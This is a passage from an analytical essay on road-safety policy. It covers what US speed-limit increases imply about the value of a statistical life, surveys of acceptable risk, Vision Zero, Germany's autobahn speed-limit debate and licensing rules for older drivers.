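That report weakens their conclusion. The panel's average was 350,000 hours of travel per life saved, and its figure for rural interstates was about four times that for other roads, which implies roughly a million hours per life on rural interstates. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's estimate, with passengers included, is about 210,000. Legislators who trusted the panel would have expected to save about five times as much time per death as they did. At $12.33 an hour, a million hours is worth more than $12 million, so a legislator could accept that trade while valuing lives as highly as almost any economist recommends.

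Other evidence available that year supported the same conclusion. Kamerud (1987), in *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, completed the panel's calculations and found that saving a life with the 55 limit cost much more on rural interstates than on other roads, and more than with other highway safety measures. Kamerud concluded that supporters of the higher limit had a strong case in the state legislatures. If the later estimate of 35% more deaths is right, those supporters were relying on figures that made the change look much safer than it was. The $1.54 million reflects the trade they actually made, which may be very different from the one they thought they were making.

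### Whether they weighed deaths against time

Ashenfelter and Greenstone's model also requires states to have compared the deaths with the time saved. As evidence, they quote a report for Indiana's transport department, published in 2000, which describes speed limits as a balance between safety and mobility and says that setting them takes "value judgments" and is a matter for politics. That supports the claim that there was a trade-off, but not that anyone calculated it.

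States also had reasons to raise the limit that had little to do with saving time, such as protecting their federal highway money, ending a conflict with drivers who ignored the old limit and keeping up with neighbouring states. If legislators valued any of these, the time saved was only part of the benefit they weighed against each death, and $1.54 million is no longer a ceiling on their VSL. For example, if ending the conflict over speeding was worth another $1 million per death to a state, it could have accepted the 65 limit with a VSL of up to $2.54 million. Nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on such benefits, so the size of the correction is unknown.

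Any costs besides deaths that legislators considered would lower the ceiling instead. Injuries are the obvious example, since a speed limit that causes more deaths also causes more injuries.

### The people outside the car

Even a well-informed legislature that weighed everything might represent only some of the people at risk. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that the decision to raise the limit reflected the preferences of a driver and voter near the median. They point out that no state reversed its decision, although one might expect reversals if voters had disliked the result. But states would also have kept the higher limit if most voters gained from it and the losers were few, scattered or unaware of their loss.

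In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) studied the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington, using hourly speed measurements, records of all highway accidents, daily pollution readings and California birth records. He compared roads within the same state, allowing for weather, daylight and traffic. A 10 mph increase in the limit raised actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. Around the affected freeways, carbon monoxide rose by 14% to 24% and nitrogen oxides by 8% to 15%.

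In the main calculation, which values a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, the 1987 increases cost society $345 million a year and saved time worth $156 million, so costs were 2.2 times benefits. Adding the effects of pollution on adult health raises the ratio to 3.5. The published ratios range from two to seven, and the higher ones come mainly from valuing personal travel time at less than a full wage.

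Van Benthem also calculated a ceiling like Ashenfelter and Greenstone's, the highest VSL at which the increase would have been worthwhile. It falls as the list of costs grows:

| Costs counted | Highest VSL that justifies the increase (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes | $5.08 million |
| Also injuries and property damage | $3.70 million |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
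| Also fetal and infant health | $1.96 million |
| Also adult health | $0.87 million |
| Only the costs that fall on the driver | $6.02 million |

The last row shows how raising the limit could be popular and still do more harm than good. A driver who values their own life at less than about $6 million gains from going faster, because people in other cars bear part of the danger and people nearby bear all of the pollution. City drivers benefit from faster rural roads but don't breathe the polluted air beside them. Van Benthem suggests that governments may have followed these voters' private preferences, or may not have known the full harm. Official documents hardly mentioned injuries or pollution, and in 1987 much of the research on air pollution and health did not yet exist.

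By Starr's distinction, people living beside a freeway bear an involuntary risk, which people supposedly tolerate only at much lower levels than a voluntary one. Van Benthem's calculation gives their deaths the same weight as drivers' deaths. If imposed risks should count for more, as Starr holds, the ratio would be above 2.2.

The health estimates are the weakest part of the case. Van Benthem took the adult effects from other research instead of measuring them. He did measure fetal deaths, and found that those in the last third of pregnancy rose by about 9%, but the rise was statistically significant only when he counted everyone within five miles of the road. The effect was smaller within three miles, which is odd if exhaust was the cause, although carbon monoxide also seems to have risen more between three and five miles out. He found no significant change in infant deaths, low birth weight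 or premature births. Without the pollution and fuel costs, the ratio falls to 1.5, which is much closer to break-even, but costs still exceed benefits at the VSL the government was using.

Counting only deaths, the two studies give similar answers for the West Coast, as the first row of the table shows. Van Benthem adjusts Ashenfelter and Greenstone's $1.54 million for passengers and inflation to 2006, which raises it to $3.28 million, and their separate estimates for California and Oregon were well above their average. The two studies reach different conclusions mostly because they count different harms.

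Van Benthem (2011), in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, objected to the comparison with the seven states that kept the 55 limit, because they were all in the Northeast, far from most of the states that raised it. A harsh winter in the Midwest could have added deaths there that would have been counted as an effect of the speed limit. The criticism is fair, but van Benthem's own comparison within states found at least as large a rise in fatal accidents, so bad weather probably doesn't explain the 35% rise.

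Traffic engineers have long set speed limits near the 85th percentile speed, the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below when traffic flows freely. This rule treats drivers' choices as evidence of a safe speed, but those choices mainly reflect the driver's own risks and gains rather than the harm to other people. According to *Lower speed limits* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the latest edition of the federal manual on road signs explicitly discourages the method in cities and suburbs.

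Cars have become cleaner since 1987, so Van Benthem expected that going from 55 to 65 mph today would do little extra harm through pollution. Emissions from newer cars start to climb steeply only at around 65 mph. The harm returns at the limits of 75 mph and up that states are now considering. At 60 mph on Iowa's two-lane roads, crashes matter much more than exhaust.

### How many deaths

All these calculations depend on how many deaths higher limits cause. Farmer estimated in 2019 that 36,760 more people died on American roads from 1993 to 2017 than would have died if states had kept their 1993 maximum limits. That is 3.8% of all road deaths in the period. The estimate for 2017 alone was 1,934 additional deaths.

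Nearly two-thirds of the total, 23,122 deaths, occurred on roads other than interstates and freeways. This estimate is less reliable than the 13,638 extra deaths on interstates and freeways, because Farmer's measure, each state's highest limit, usually applies to an interstate. Its connection to other roads is indirect: a higher top limit may get drivers used to going faster everywhere, or states that raised it may have raised other limits too. The statistical model also has no separate baseline for each state, although it allows for correlation between years in the same state. Albalate found that the states that later went above 65 mph already had more deaths per mile before the repeal, and some of that difference may have ended up in the estimate.

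A few researchers have found small or even beneficial effects. Farmer cites a 1991 study by Chang, Carter and Chen in which deaths rose after the 1987 change but returned to normal within about a year, as drivers got used to the new speed. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, estimated that the 65 mph limit cut statewide deaths per mile by 3.4% to 5.1%. In an earlier report with the same title, Lave and Elias (1992) explained how this could happen. Police who no longer had to chase speeders on interstates could patrol more dangerous roads, and the faster interstates would draw drivers off those roads.

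The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. With about 45,000 road deaths a year nationally, a cut of 3.4% to 5.1% in most states would have saved well over 1,000 lives a year. Federal safety officials estimated that the higher limit caused almost 2,000 extra deaths between 1987 and 1990, or about 500 a year. For a net saving that large, the moves by police and drivers would have had to prevent several times as many deaths as the faster interstates caused. Van Benthem found only a little traffic moving between roads on the West Coast. Lund and Rauch, two researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, replied in 1992 that rural interstates account for so few deaths that a real increase there could go unnoticed in a statewide total.

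Even if Lave and Elias were right about 1987, states could have gained only once from freeing police for other work. States had patrolled interstates closely to protect their federal funding, and the 1995 repeal removed that pressure. A state that now raises its limit from 70 to 75 mph has no such patrols to reassign.

Another argument for higher limits is that setting them closer to the speeds people actually drive might reduce variation in speed. Cars travelling much faster or slower than the rest cause more crashes. *Effects of the 65 MPH Speed Limit on Injury Morbidity and Mortality*, a paper reposted in 2015, suggests that variation could instead increase, because some drivers prefer 55 and will stay there while others speed up. When Utah raised the limit from 75 to 80 mph on parts of an interstate, average speeds rose but the variation did not fall, and drivers became more than twice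 as likely to exceed 80, according to the IIHS.

Newer studies mostly find more crashes after limits are raised. The same summary reports a 2024 study of Texas freeways, where crashes that killed or injured someone rose by 14% after the limit went from 70 to 75 mph. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring organisation, found more mixed results on 12 roads, six with raised limits and six with lowered ones. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *First do no harm*, an account of that work, reports that crashes increased on two interstates with raised limits and that higher limits seemed to save little time.

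Higher limits fairly clearly made interstates deadlier, but it is unclear by how much. Farmer's 8.5% per 5 mph works out at about 18% for a 10 mph increase. Three early studies of rural interstates found rises of 15% to 22% after the 1987 change, while Ashenfelter and Greenstone found 35%, and van Benthem's range starts at 34%. Part of the difference is probably because Farmer's category includes urban freeways, where limits often rose less than the state's maximum, which would lower the average effect. But the early studies looked only at rural interstates and still found smaller rises than Ashenfelter and Greenstone did. To estimate what would have happened anyway, the early studies mostly used earlier trends in deaths, while the later work used other roads, and it isn't clear which comparison was better.

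The difference can decide whether a new increase passes the government's test. Missouri is raising the limit on some rural interstates from 70 to 75 mph. Suppose such a road has 0.8 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and average speeds rise by 1.5 mph, roughly what the 1987 response suggests. Over 100 million vehicle miles, the higher speed would save about 30,000 hours of driving, worth about $1 million with 1.7 people per vehicle and time valued at $20 an hour. Farmer's 8.5% would add 0.068 deaths, so Missouri would be accepting one death for about $15 million of saved time, just above the federal value of $14.2 million. If deaths rose at the rate Ashenfelter and Greenstone found, about 16% for 5 mph, the figure would be about $8 million and the change would fail the test. Both figures leave out injuries, fuel and pollution.

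## Stated risk tolerance on the road

A state may raise its speed limit without knowing how many more people will die, so its choice is weak evidence of how much risk its people accept. Researchers can ask people directly, but survey respondents don't have to pay for the safety they ask for, and people tend to want more safety when it is free. Governments also state what risk they accept when they set official targets, and several have declared that the only acceptable number of road deaths is zero.

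### Asking how safe is safe enough

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested an alternative to Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from accident records. In *How safe is safe enough*, they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including motor vehicles, nuclear power and smoking. Some participants rated the benefits to society. Others rated the risk of dying, giving the least risky item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20.

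Everyone then said how much safer each item had to be, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. The instructions defined acceptable risk as the level at which more safety no longer justified restricting or changing the activity, as distinct from the ideal risk, which would be zero.

Participants judged most current risks to be too high, and their ratings of current risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit. Starr had assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a reasonable balance between risk and benefit. If people think the balance is wrong, the accident record shows what they have put up with, which may be very different from what they would choose.

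*How safe is safe enough* found Starr's pattern in the risk levels participants said they would accept, but not in their perceptions of existing risks and benefits. When participants adjusted each risk to an acceptable level, they set higher limits for more beneficial activities. They also allowed more risk from voluntary activities, as Starr had claimed, and from familiar and controllable ones.

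The numbers themselves shouldn't guide policy, because the participants came from one politically active group and the instructions mentioned cost without giving an amount. Someone who says cars should be five times safer might change their mind if they learned that this would mean driving at 20 mph. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the psychology and political science of the question and doubted that researchers could identify any socially acceptable threshold.

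### Putting a price in the question

Economists add the missing cost by asking people how much they would pay for a particular cut in risk. In a typical survey, respondents state the most they would pay each year for a car safety device that lowers their yearly chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 100,000. Dividing the average answer by the risk reduction gives a value of a statistical life (VSL).

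The answers often fail a simple test. For risks this small, someone who would pay $50 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $100 for a cut of 2 in 100,000, because they are buying twice as much of the same thing and neither sum makes much difference to their income. In practice many people offer the same amount, or slightly more. Suppose the average offer rises only from $50 to $60:

$$\frac{\$50}{1/100{,}000} = \$5 \text{ million} \qquad \frac{\$60}{2/100{,}000} = \$3 \text{ million}$$

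The same people appear to value a life at $5 million or $3 million, depending on which question they got. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Respondents may not grasp the difference between 1 and 2 in 100,000, or they may be naming a sum that seems decent to give for road safety, however much safety it provides.

Better survey questions help somewhat. In 2001 Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked Americans how much they would pay for side airbags, and showed some of them the risk as a few marked dots among thousands. Those who saw the dots gave amounts roughly in proportion to the risk reduction, and those without a visual aid did not. This suggests that a large part of the problem is that people misunderstand the risk. But the dots don't correct another known problem, which is that people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do.

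British researchers in the 1990s almost entirely avoided asking people about tiny probabilities. They first asked how much money avoiding a non-fatal injury was worth to people, and then what risk of death they would accept from a medical treatment that would spare them the injury. If someone values avoiding the injury at £10,000 and would accept a 1-in-100 risk of death to avoid it, the implied VSL is £10,000 divided by 0.01, or £1 million. The British government adopted a figure of about that size for road safety and has since raised it as incomes have grown. The main survey had 167 respondents, a small sample for decisions about a whole country's roads.

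Despite these faults, a willingness-to-pay survey has one advantage over the $1.54 million ceiling from American speed limits. The researcher tells respondents how large the risk is, whereas legislators in 1987 may have misjudged it by a factor of five.

### What drivers call dangerous and what they do

*2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the results of the AAA Foundation's annual survey. In the summer of 2025, 2,699 Americans who had driven in the previous month answered it online. They rated how dangerous various driving habits were, said whether people important to them would disapprove, and reported whether they had done these things themselves in the past 30 days.

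| Behaviour | Very or extremely dangerous | People important to them would disapprove | Did it in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% |
| Running a red light | 78% | 95% | 28% |
| Typing a text or email by hand | 93% | 94% | 28% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 95% | 98% | 20% |
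| Driving when possibly over the alcohol limit | 93% | 97% | 7% |

The 48% who call freeway speeding very dangerous and the 48% who do it could be entirely different people, so the matching figures don't prove hypocrisy. The evidence of contradiction is stronger for drowsy driving. If 95% rate it very dangerous and 20% did it, at least 15% must be in both groups. By the same arithmetic, the overlap for texting is at least 20%.

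For speeding, the overlap between drivers who call it dangerous and drivers who do it appears only if "moderately dangerous" counts as dangerous. About 82% rated it at least moderately dangerous, so at least 29% of drivers had recently sped despite rating it that way. Most of them did so rarely, since only 13% of drivers said they went 15 mph over the limit regularly or fairly often. Americans seem to treat speeding as a different kind of offence from drunk driving, although federal officials link speeding to almost 30% of road deaths, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding*.

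Some 78% of respondents also said they drove more safely than other people, while 1% said they drove less safely. That helps explain why support fell as measures became more likely to affect the person answering. Requiring a speed limiter for people convicted of serious speeding had 72% support, requiring a device in every new car that warns the driver about speeding had 59%, and using cameras to automatically ticket anyone more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets had 47%.

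### Zero as an official target

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Taken literally, this is the strictest possible risk tolerance, because it treats any road death as at best tolerable, not acceptable.

The policy also changed who answers for a crash. Traditionally, most of the blame fell on the driver who made the mistake. Under Vision Zero, road users must still follow the rules, but the people who design and run the roads must assume that some won't, and build roads where mistakes don't kill. Planners base speed limits on what a human body can survive. Where cars mix with pedestrians, the limit should be about 30 km/h (19 mph). Where cars could collide head-on, it should be about 70 km/h (43 mph), unless a barrier separates the two directions.

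Sweden's spending and speed limits lagged behind the goal. The country put cheap cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, which prevented many head-on crashes. On others it lowered the limit from 90 to 80 km/h, still above what the principle allows, and it raised the limit on its best motorways from 110 to 120. Parliament wanted annual deaths to fall from 541 in 1997 to about 270 by 2007, but the 2007 total was 471. Deaths have since fallen to just over 200 a year, one of the lowest rates in the world. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since Britain cut its road deaths by more than half over the same period without a national zero target.

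The gap between targets and results is wider elsewhere. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to eliminate traffic deaths by 2025, but had around 300 in 2024, far more than when it made the promise. The US Department of Transportation adopted zero deaths as its goal in 2022, while still valuing a statistical life at a fixed sum, now $14.2 million. These positions conflict. The last deaths are the most expensive to prevent, so an agency that rejects measures costing much more than $14.2 million per life saved will stop well short of zero. The conflict is still a long way from mattering, with 36,640 American road deaths projected for 2025.

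Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued in 1999 that taking the goal literally could kill more people than it saved. Road safety spending comes out of people's incomes or other public services, and poorer people die younger. Suppose that every $50 million spent leads to one additional death from other causes. A barrier that costs $10 million per life saved then prevents five deaths for each one it causes, but a tunnel that costs $100 million per life saved causes two deaths for each one it prevents. A state that pursued zero regardless of cost would eventually fund many projects that, like the tunnel, cause more deaths than they prevent.

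The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly income affects health, which is hard to measure, partly because illness also makes people poor. The argument also applies only to a state that spends without limit, which Sweden never did. Swedish philosophers, including Sven Ove Hansson, replied that a goal can be rational even if nobody expects to reach it, as long as it guides and motivates people to get closer to it.

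Elvik later estimated, in 2003, that Norway and Sweden could prevent more than half of their road deaths by adopting every measure that passed a cost-benefit test, while their actual policies would prevent 10% to 15%. Both countries were therefore spending too little on safety even by the standard of cost-benefit analysis, and there was little risk of overspending.

### The autobahn

Germany has also adopted the zero goal, yet about 70% of its motorway network has no speed limit, only a recommended speed of 130 km/h (81 mph). West Germany capped autobahn speeds at 100 km/h in November 1973, during the oil crisis that produced the American 55 mph law, and lifted the cap four months later. The motoring club ADAC campaigned against such limits with the slogan "Freie Fahrt für freie Bürger" (free driving for free citizens).

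Support for a general speed limit has since grown among ADAC's own members. In 2019, 50% opposed a limit and 45% supported one, according to ADAC. By 2024, 40% were against and 55% in favour, and ADAC's *Autobahn-Tempolimit* (2025) reports 41% and 55% a year later. Other surveys also find majority support, though it isn't always growing. In Targobank's *Autostudie 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,021 drivers, 57% wanted a general limit, down from 63% in 2024, and 42% didn't. An October survey described in *Tempolimit* (2026) found that 57% of petrol and diesel car drivers viewed a limit positively, compared with 68% of electric car drivers.

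taz's *Tempolimit* (2026) reported an estimate by Siegfried Brockmann, an accident researcher at the Björn Steiger Stiftung, a road safety and emergency care foundation, that a 130 km/h limit would prevent 25% to 30% of autobahn deaths, or 70 to 90 a year. That is only about 3% of all German road deaths, or roughly one death per million residents per year. The foundation's study notes that the effect of very high speeds is difficult to isolate because official crash categories mix very different accidents.

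ADAC estimates that a limit would push some drivers onto country roads, where the risk is much higher, and so cause about 75 additional deaths, enough to cancel the benefit. That figure assumes a limit of 120 km/h, and a limit of 130 should divert fewer people. Van Benthem also found that little traffic changed roads when American limits went up. Diversion is likely to cause some additional deaths, but probably far fewer than 75.

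The 2026 fuel shock gave supporters of a speed limit their best chance in decades. In March the International Energy Agency urged its 32 member countries to cut speed limits by at least 10 km/h. Wurzbacher (2026), in *Runter vom Gas, weg vom Öl!*, pointed out that Germany was the only member without a general motorway limit, and 13 environmental and transport groups called for one. In April the Greens introduced a bill for a 130 km/h limit, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes (Tempolimit)* (Michaelsen, Verlinden and colleagues, 2026). It argued for the limit first on fuel prices and then on climate and safety, and contrasted the goal of zero road deaths with the 2,770 people who died on German roads in 2025.

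The governing coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) instead chose a temporary cut in fuel tax, which reached its final reading on 24 April, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 75. Sitzung* (2026), the record of the federal parliament. In June the transport committee recommended rejecting the Green bill. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the far-right AfD voted against it, and only the Greens and the Left voted for it, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026).

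Orthey (2026), speaking for the CDU/CSU in July, told parliament that the government relied on personal responsibility and technology instead of bans. He cited compulsory seat belts, airbags and driver assistance systems as examples of what had made driving safer. The seat belt requirement is a law that restricts drivers' freedom for the sake of safety.

Steffen Bilger, Germany's transport minister since late July, has ruled out a general speed limit on autobahns for this government's term, according to *Verkehrsminister lehnt generelles Tempolimit auf Autobahnen ab* (2026). He argues that autobahns are already safer than most European motorways that have limits. Hesse (2026) rightly objects in *Tempolimit auf Autobahnen* that this comparison doesn't show how much safer a limit would make autobahns.

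### Why a majority hasn't been enough

Bilger's other argument is about how strongly people feel. In November he told a television audience that many opponents would experience a speed limit as a loss of freedom, and that it would deepen the country's divisions, according to *Verkehrsminister Bilger gegen Einführung eines Tempolimits*. If the 42% who oppose a limit care enough to change their vote and the 57% who support one don't, a politician loses votes by siding with the majority.

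The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Basic Thinking's *Umfrage zu Tempolimit und Verbrenner-Aus* (2024) reports that a survey by the economic research institute RWI found 63% support for a 130 km/h limit, more than in 2019. Fewer people had no opinion on the limit than on any other transport measure in the survey. People on both sides feel strongly, and strong feelings block a limit only if opponents care more than supporters do, or if opponents are concentrated among the voters a governing party needs. Such a concentration is plausible for the CDU/CSU.

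Coalition bargaining is a more concrete explanation. German governments almost always need more than one party, and partners agree not to vote with the opposition. In 2021 the SPD and the Greens, who both wanted a speed limit, formed a government with the pro-business Free Democrats, who didn't want one and held 92 of the coalition's 416 seats. Nehra's *German coalition parties commit to no speed limit on the autobahn* reported that the three agreed there would be no limit, and that the Greens gave up a campaign promise. According to the Deutscher Bundestag record, the SPD told the transport committee a year later that it had favoured 130 km/h since 2007 but had to reject a motion for a limit because of the coalition agreement.

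But a veto matters only if there is a majority to block. The SPD, the Greens and the Left together had a majority after the 2013 election, with 320 of 631 seats, but the SPD governed with the CDU/CSU instead. After 2021 the three parties were six seats short of a majority, and since 2025 they have been 47 short. In the current parliament, the limit would probably fail even if every SPD member were free to support it. Many voters who favour a limit evidently choose their party for other reasons, as is normal, so a majority view on one issue can go unrepresented for decades.

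The polls may also overstate support for a speed limit, because some people give the answer that sounds responsible, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Zhang and Steinbach list this among the limitations of their own survey. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because nearly half of American drivers admitted to going 15 mph over the limit, and ADAC members could once say without embarrassment that they opposed a limit, since most of them did.

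Drivers may also support a limit mainly because it would slow down everyone else. In a 2024 survey, 76% of ADAC members found it stressful when other drivers followed closely at high speed. A driver who goes 160 km/h today can be consistent in voting for a limit of 130, because slowing down alone makes the trip longer and fast cars would still come up from behind, whereas a law would slow them too. Other supporters may expect to keep driving as fast as before, and their support could shrink once police began to enforce the limit.

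A trial would show which kind of supporter is more common. The Green bill required the government to report on deaths, fuel use and prices within five months of the law taking effect. Arizona's proposed experiment on one stretch of road is too small to detect a moderate change in deaths, but the whole autobahn network has about 290 deaths a year. About 120 people would normally die in five months, and Brockmann's estimate implies 30 to 36 fewer deaths. A total of that size typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance, so an effect as large as he expects would probably be visible if compared with the same months of earlier years.

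## Older-driver licensing

US states have mostly moved away from compulsory driving tests for older people, even though most voters are under 75 and drivers tend to favour safety rules that restrict somebody else. On 1 July 2026, for example, Illinois raised the age at which drivers must retake a road test from 79 to 87. Such tests probably prevent few deaths, so dropping them can be sensible, but the politicians who did so often had other reasons. In Japan and Britain, particular deaths led governments to tighten their rules or propose to.

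### Crashes per mile and per driver

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), Brian Tefft divided the number of US drivers of each age in police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015 by the miles that people of that age drove.

| Driver's age | Drivers in crashes per 100 million miles | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
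| 16–17 | 1,432 | 3.75 |
| 20–24 | 572 | 2.15 |
| 30–39 | 328 | 1.20 |
| 60–69 | 241 | 1.04 |
| 70–79 | 301 | 1.79 |
| 80 and over | 432 | 3.85 |

Per mile driven, drivers of 80 and over had about a third more crashes than drivers between 30 and 59, but about three times as many fatal crashes. The youngest drivers crashed more than three times as often as the oldest. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) shows a similar curve in newer figures for fatal crashes. In 2022 the rate was 7.9 per 100 million miles for drivers of 85 and over and 7.5 for teenagers. No five-year age group between 30 and 69 exceeded 2.6.

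Older drivers look safer when crashes are counted per driver instead of per mile, because they drive less. Cox's *Older drivers*, a research summary for the IIHS, reports that since 2015 drivers in their 70s have had fewer fatal crashes per licence holder than drivers aged 35 to 54. A licensing office decides whether someone may drive for the next few years, so the yearly rate per driver is a better guide than the rate per mile to how much danger a licence creates.

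The crash rate per mile may also exaggerate the danger of older drivers. People who drive little do most of it on city streets, with junctions and pedestrians, while people who drive a lot spend more time on safer motorways. Langford, Koppel and colleagues (2006), in *A Re-assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk*, described a survey that matched drivers by the distance they covered in a year. In that comparison, most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than drivers of other ages. Only those who drove very little, just over 10% of the older drivers, had more crashes as they aged. Some of them may have driven little because their health was failing, so low mileage could be a warning sign as well as a source of statistical distortion.

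### How much of the excess is frailty

An 85-year-old is much more likely than a 40-year-old to die in the same crash. Li, Braver and Chen (2003), in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates*, separated this effect from bad driving by splitting the death rate in two:

$$\frac{\text{driver deaths}}{\text{miles}} = \frac{\text{driver deaths}}{\text{drivers in crashes}} \times \frac{\text{drivers in crashes}}{\text{miles}}$$

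The first factor on the right measures frailty, and the second measures how often people crash. In US data from 1993 to 1997, men of 80 and over died at 13 times the rate per mile of men aged 30 to 59. They were 4.3 times as likely to die once in a crash and had 3.0 times as many crashes. To turn two multiplied factors into shares, Li and colleagues took logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 4.3}{\ln 4.3 + \ln 3.0} = \frac{1.46}{2.56} \approx 57\%$$

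Frailty explained 57% of the excess among the oldest men and 63% among the oldest women. It explained 87% among men aged 70 to 74, who crashed only slightly more than younger men.

These shares are based on logarithms and are easy to misread. The oldest men's death rate would still have been 4.3 times that of younger men if they had crashed no more often, and 3 times if they had been no more fragile. The calculation probably understates frailty, because a minor crash that injures an old driver is more likely to reach police records than one that leaves a young driver unhurt. Older drivers' crash rate has also fallen relative to that of middle-aged drivers, from about three times as high in the 1990s to about 1.35 times in Tefft's data, although the two studies measured mileage differently.

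### The danger to other people

In 2024, 5,322 people died in US crashes that involved a driver of 70 or over. More than half of them, 3,001, were the older drivers, and 714 were their passengers, who are usually old too. Another 1,582 were in other vehicles, on motorcycles or bicycles, or on foot, compared with 5,783 such deaths in crashes involving drivers under 30.

Dividing these deaths by the miles each age group drove in 2022 gives about 0.96 deaths of outsiders per 100 million miles for drivers aged 70 and over, 0.66 for those aged 30 to 69, and 2.35 for those under 30. By this measure, an older driver is about 45% more dangerous to others than a middle-aged one and less than half as dangerous as a young one. Tefft's figures for 2014–15 suggest a smaller difference between older and middle-aged drivers. In those figures, the rate for drivers aged 80 and over was 22% higher than for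 those aged 30 to 59, and drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate.

These rates include crashes that someone else caused. RAND's *A Risk to Themselves* (2010) estimated that drivers aged 65 and over were only 16% more likely per mile to cause a crash than those aged 25 to 64. Drivers aged 65 and over made up 15% of licensed drivers and caused 7% of crashes, while those aged 15 to 24 made up 13% and caused 43%.

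As drivers age, they make up a steadily larger share of the people killed in their own crashes. Dellinger and colleagues, in *Risk to self versus risk to others* (2004), counted crash deaths by the driver's age. Other people, including passengers, made up 63% of the dead when the driver was a teenager and 19% when the driver was 85 or over.

### What testing achieves

In the United States, requiring older drivers to renew their licenses in person seems to prevent more deaths than testing their driving. In a 2004 *JAMA* study, David Grabowski and colleagues compared 48 states from 1990 to 2000. In-person renewal was associated with a 17% lower death rate among drivers aged 85 and over. Vision tests, road tests and shorter renewal periods made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for in-person renewal.

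*Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (Tefft, 2014) extended the comparison to 46 states and 26 years. Tefft compared changes among older drivers with changes among drivers aged 40 to 54 to cancel out anything that made the roads safer for everyone. In-person renewal was associated with 31% fewer drivers aged 85 and over in fatal crashes, with a confidence interval of 3% to 52%. A vision test had a similar effect where people could otherwise renew by post or online, but no further effect where they already had to renew in person. None of the rules had a detectable effect on drivers under 85. Tefft found no benefit from road tests, but only two or three states required them.

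Tefft counted crashes per resident, so he could not tell whether the visits took dangerous drivers off the road or just led more people to stop driving. The same question comes up in almost every study of the subject.

States have nevertheless been abandoning in-person visits. *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 states, mostly in the Midwest, from 2000 to 2019. Seven of them changed how often drivers had to renew or appear in person, and all seven loosened the rules. Injury rates among drivers of 75 and over were 18% higher under the looser rules after a five-year lag, but the interval runs from no increase to a 39% increase. Crash rates among drivers of 65 to 74 were 8% higher in states that rarely required a visit. When the analysis included only states that had changed their rules, the difference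 was 2%, which could be chance.

*Some consequences of different older driver licensing procedures in Australia*, by Langford, Fitzharris and Newstead, compares Victoria, which assessed nobody on the basis of age, with the other Australian states. Cox reports that drivers aged 80 and over had no fewer fatal and serious crashes in the states with compulsory medical or road tests, and that some of those states had significantly more. The states differ in other ways, so the tests probably didn't cause the extra crashes, but these results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from testing.

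From 1999 to 2006, New Zealand required drivers aged 80 and over to pass a 20-minute road test every two years. *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers* (Keall and Woodbury, 2014) found no change in licences, driving, walking or injuries when the test began or ended. An earlier study had found that each failure was associated with 33% higher odds of a crash in the next two years, so the test did measure something about crash risk, but only about 5% of applicants ultimately failed.

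Those two numbers show why the effect was so small. Suppose a test removes 5% of drivers and each of them is 33% more likely to crash than the rest. It prevents

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1.33}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 1.33} \approx 6.5\%$$

of the group's crashes. Taking licences from 5% of drivers at random would prevent 5%, so picking out the worse drivers adds only 1.5 percentage points. People who never pass may be worse than the 33% implies, and others may give up before trying. On the other hand, those who fail probably drive less than average.

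### Fewer crashes, more injuries on foot

People who stop driving still have to travel. In 2006, Denmark began screening older drivers for cognitive problems when they renewed their licences. Siren and Meng (2012), in *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, compared road deaths before and after the change. Older drivers became no safer, but more older people died as pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users. Deaths among younger people travelling the same way did not rise significantly, so walking and cycling probably did not become more dangerous in general.

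Japan adopted a similar policy on a much larger scale in 2009, when it introduced a cognitive test for drivers aged 75 and over. At first, a poor result rarely led to the loss of a licence. *Effect of a cognitive test at license renewal for older drivers* (Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara) compared drivers aged 75 and over with those aged 70 to 74, who were exempt, and found no clear benefit. Since 2017, people who do badly on the test have had to see a doctor, and those diagnosed with dementia lose their licence.

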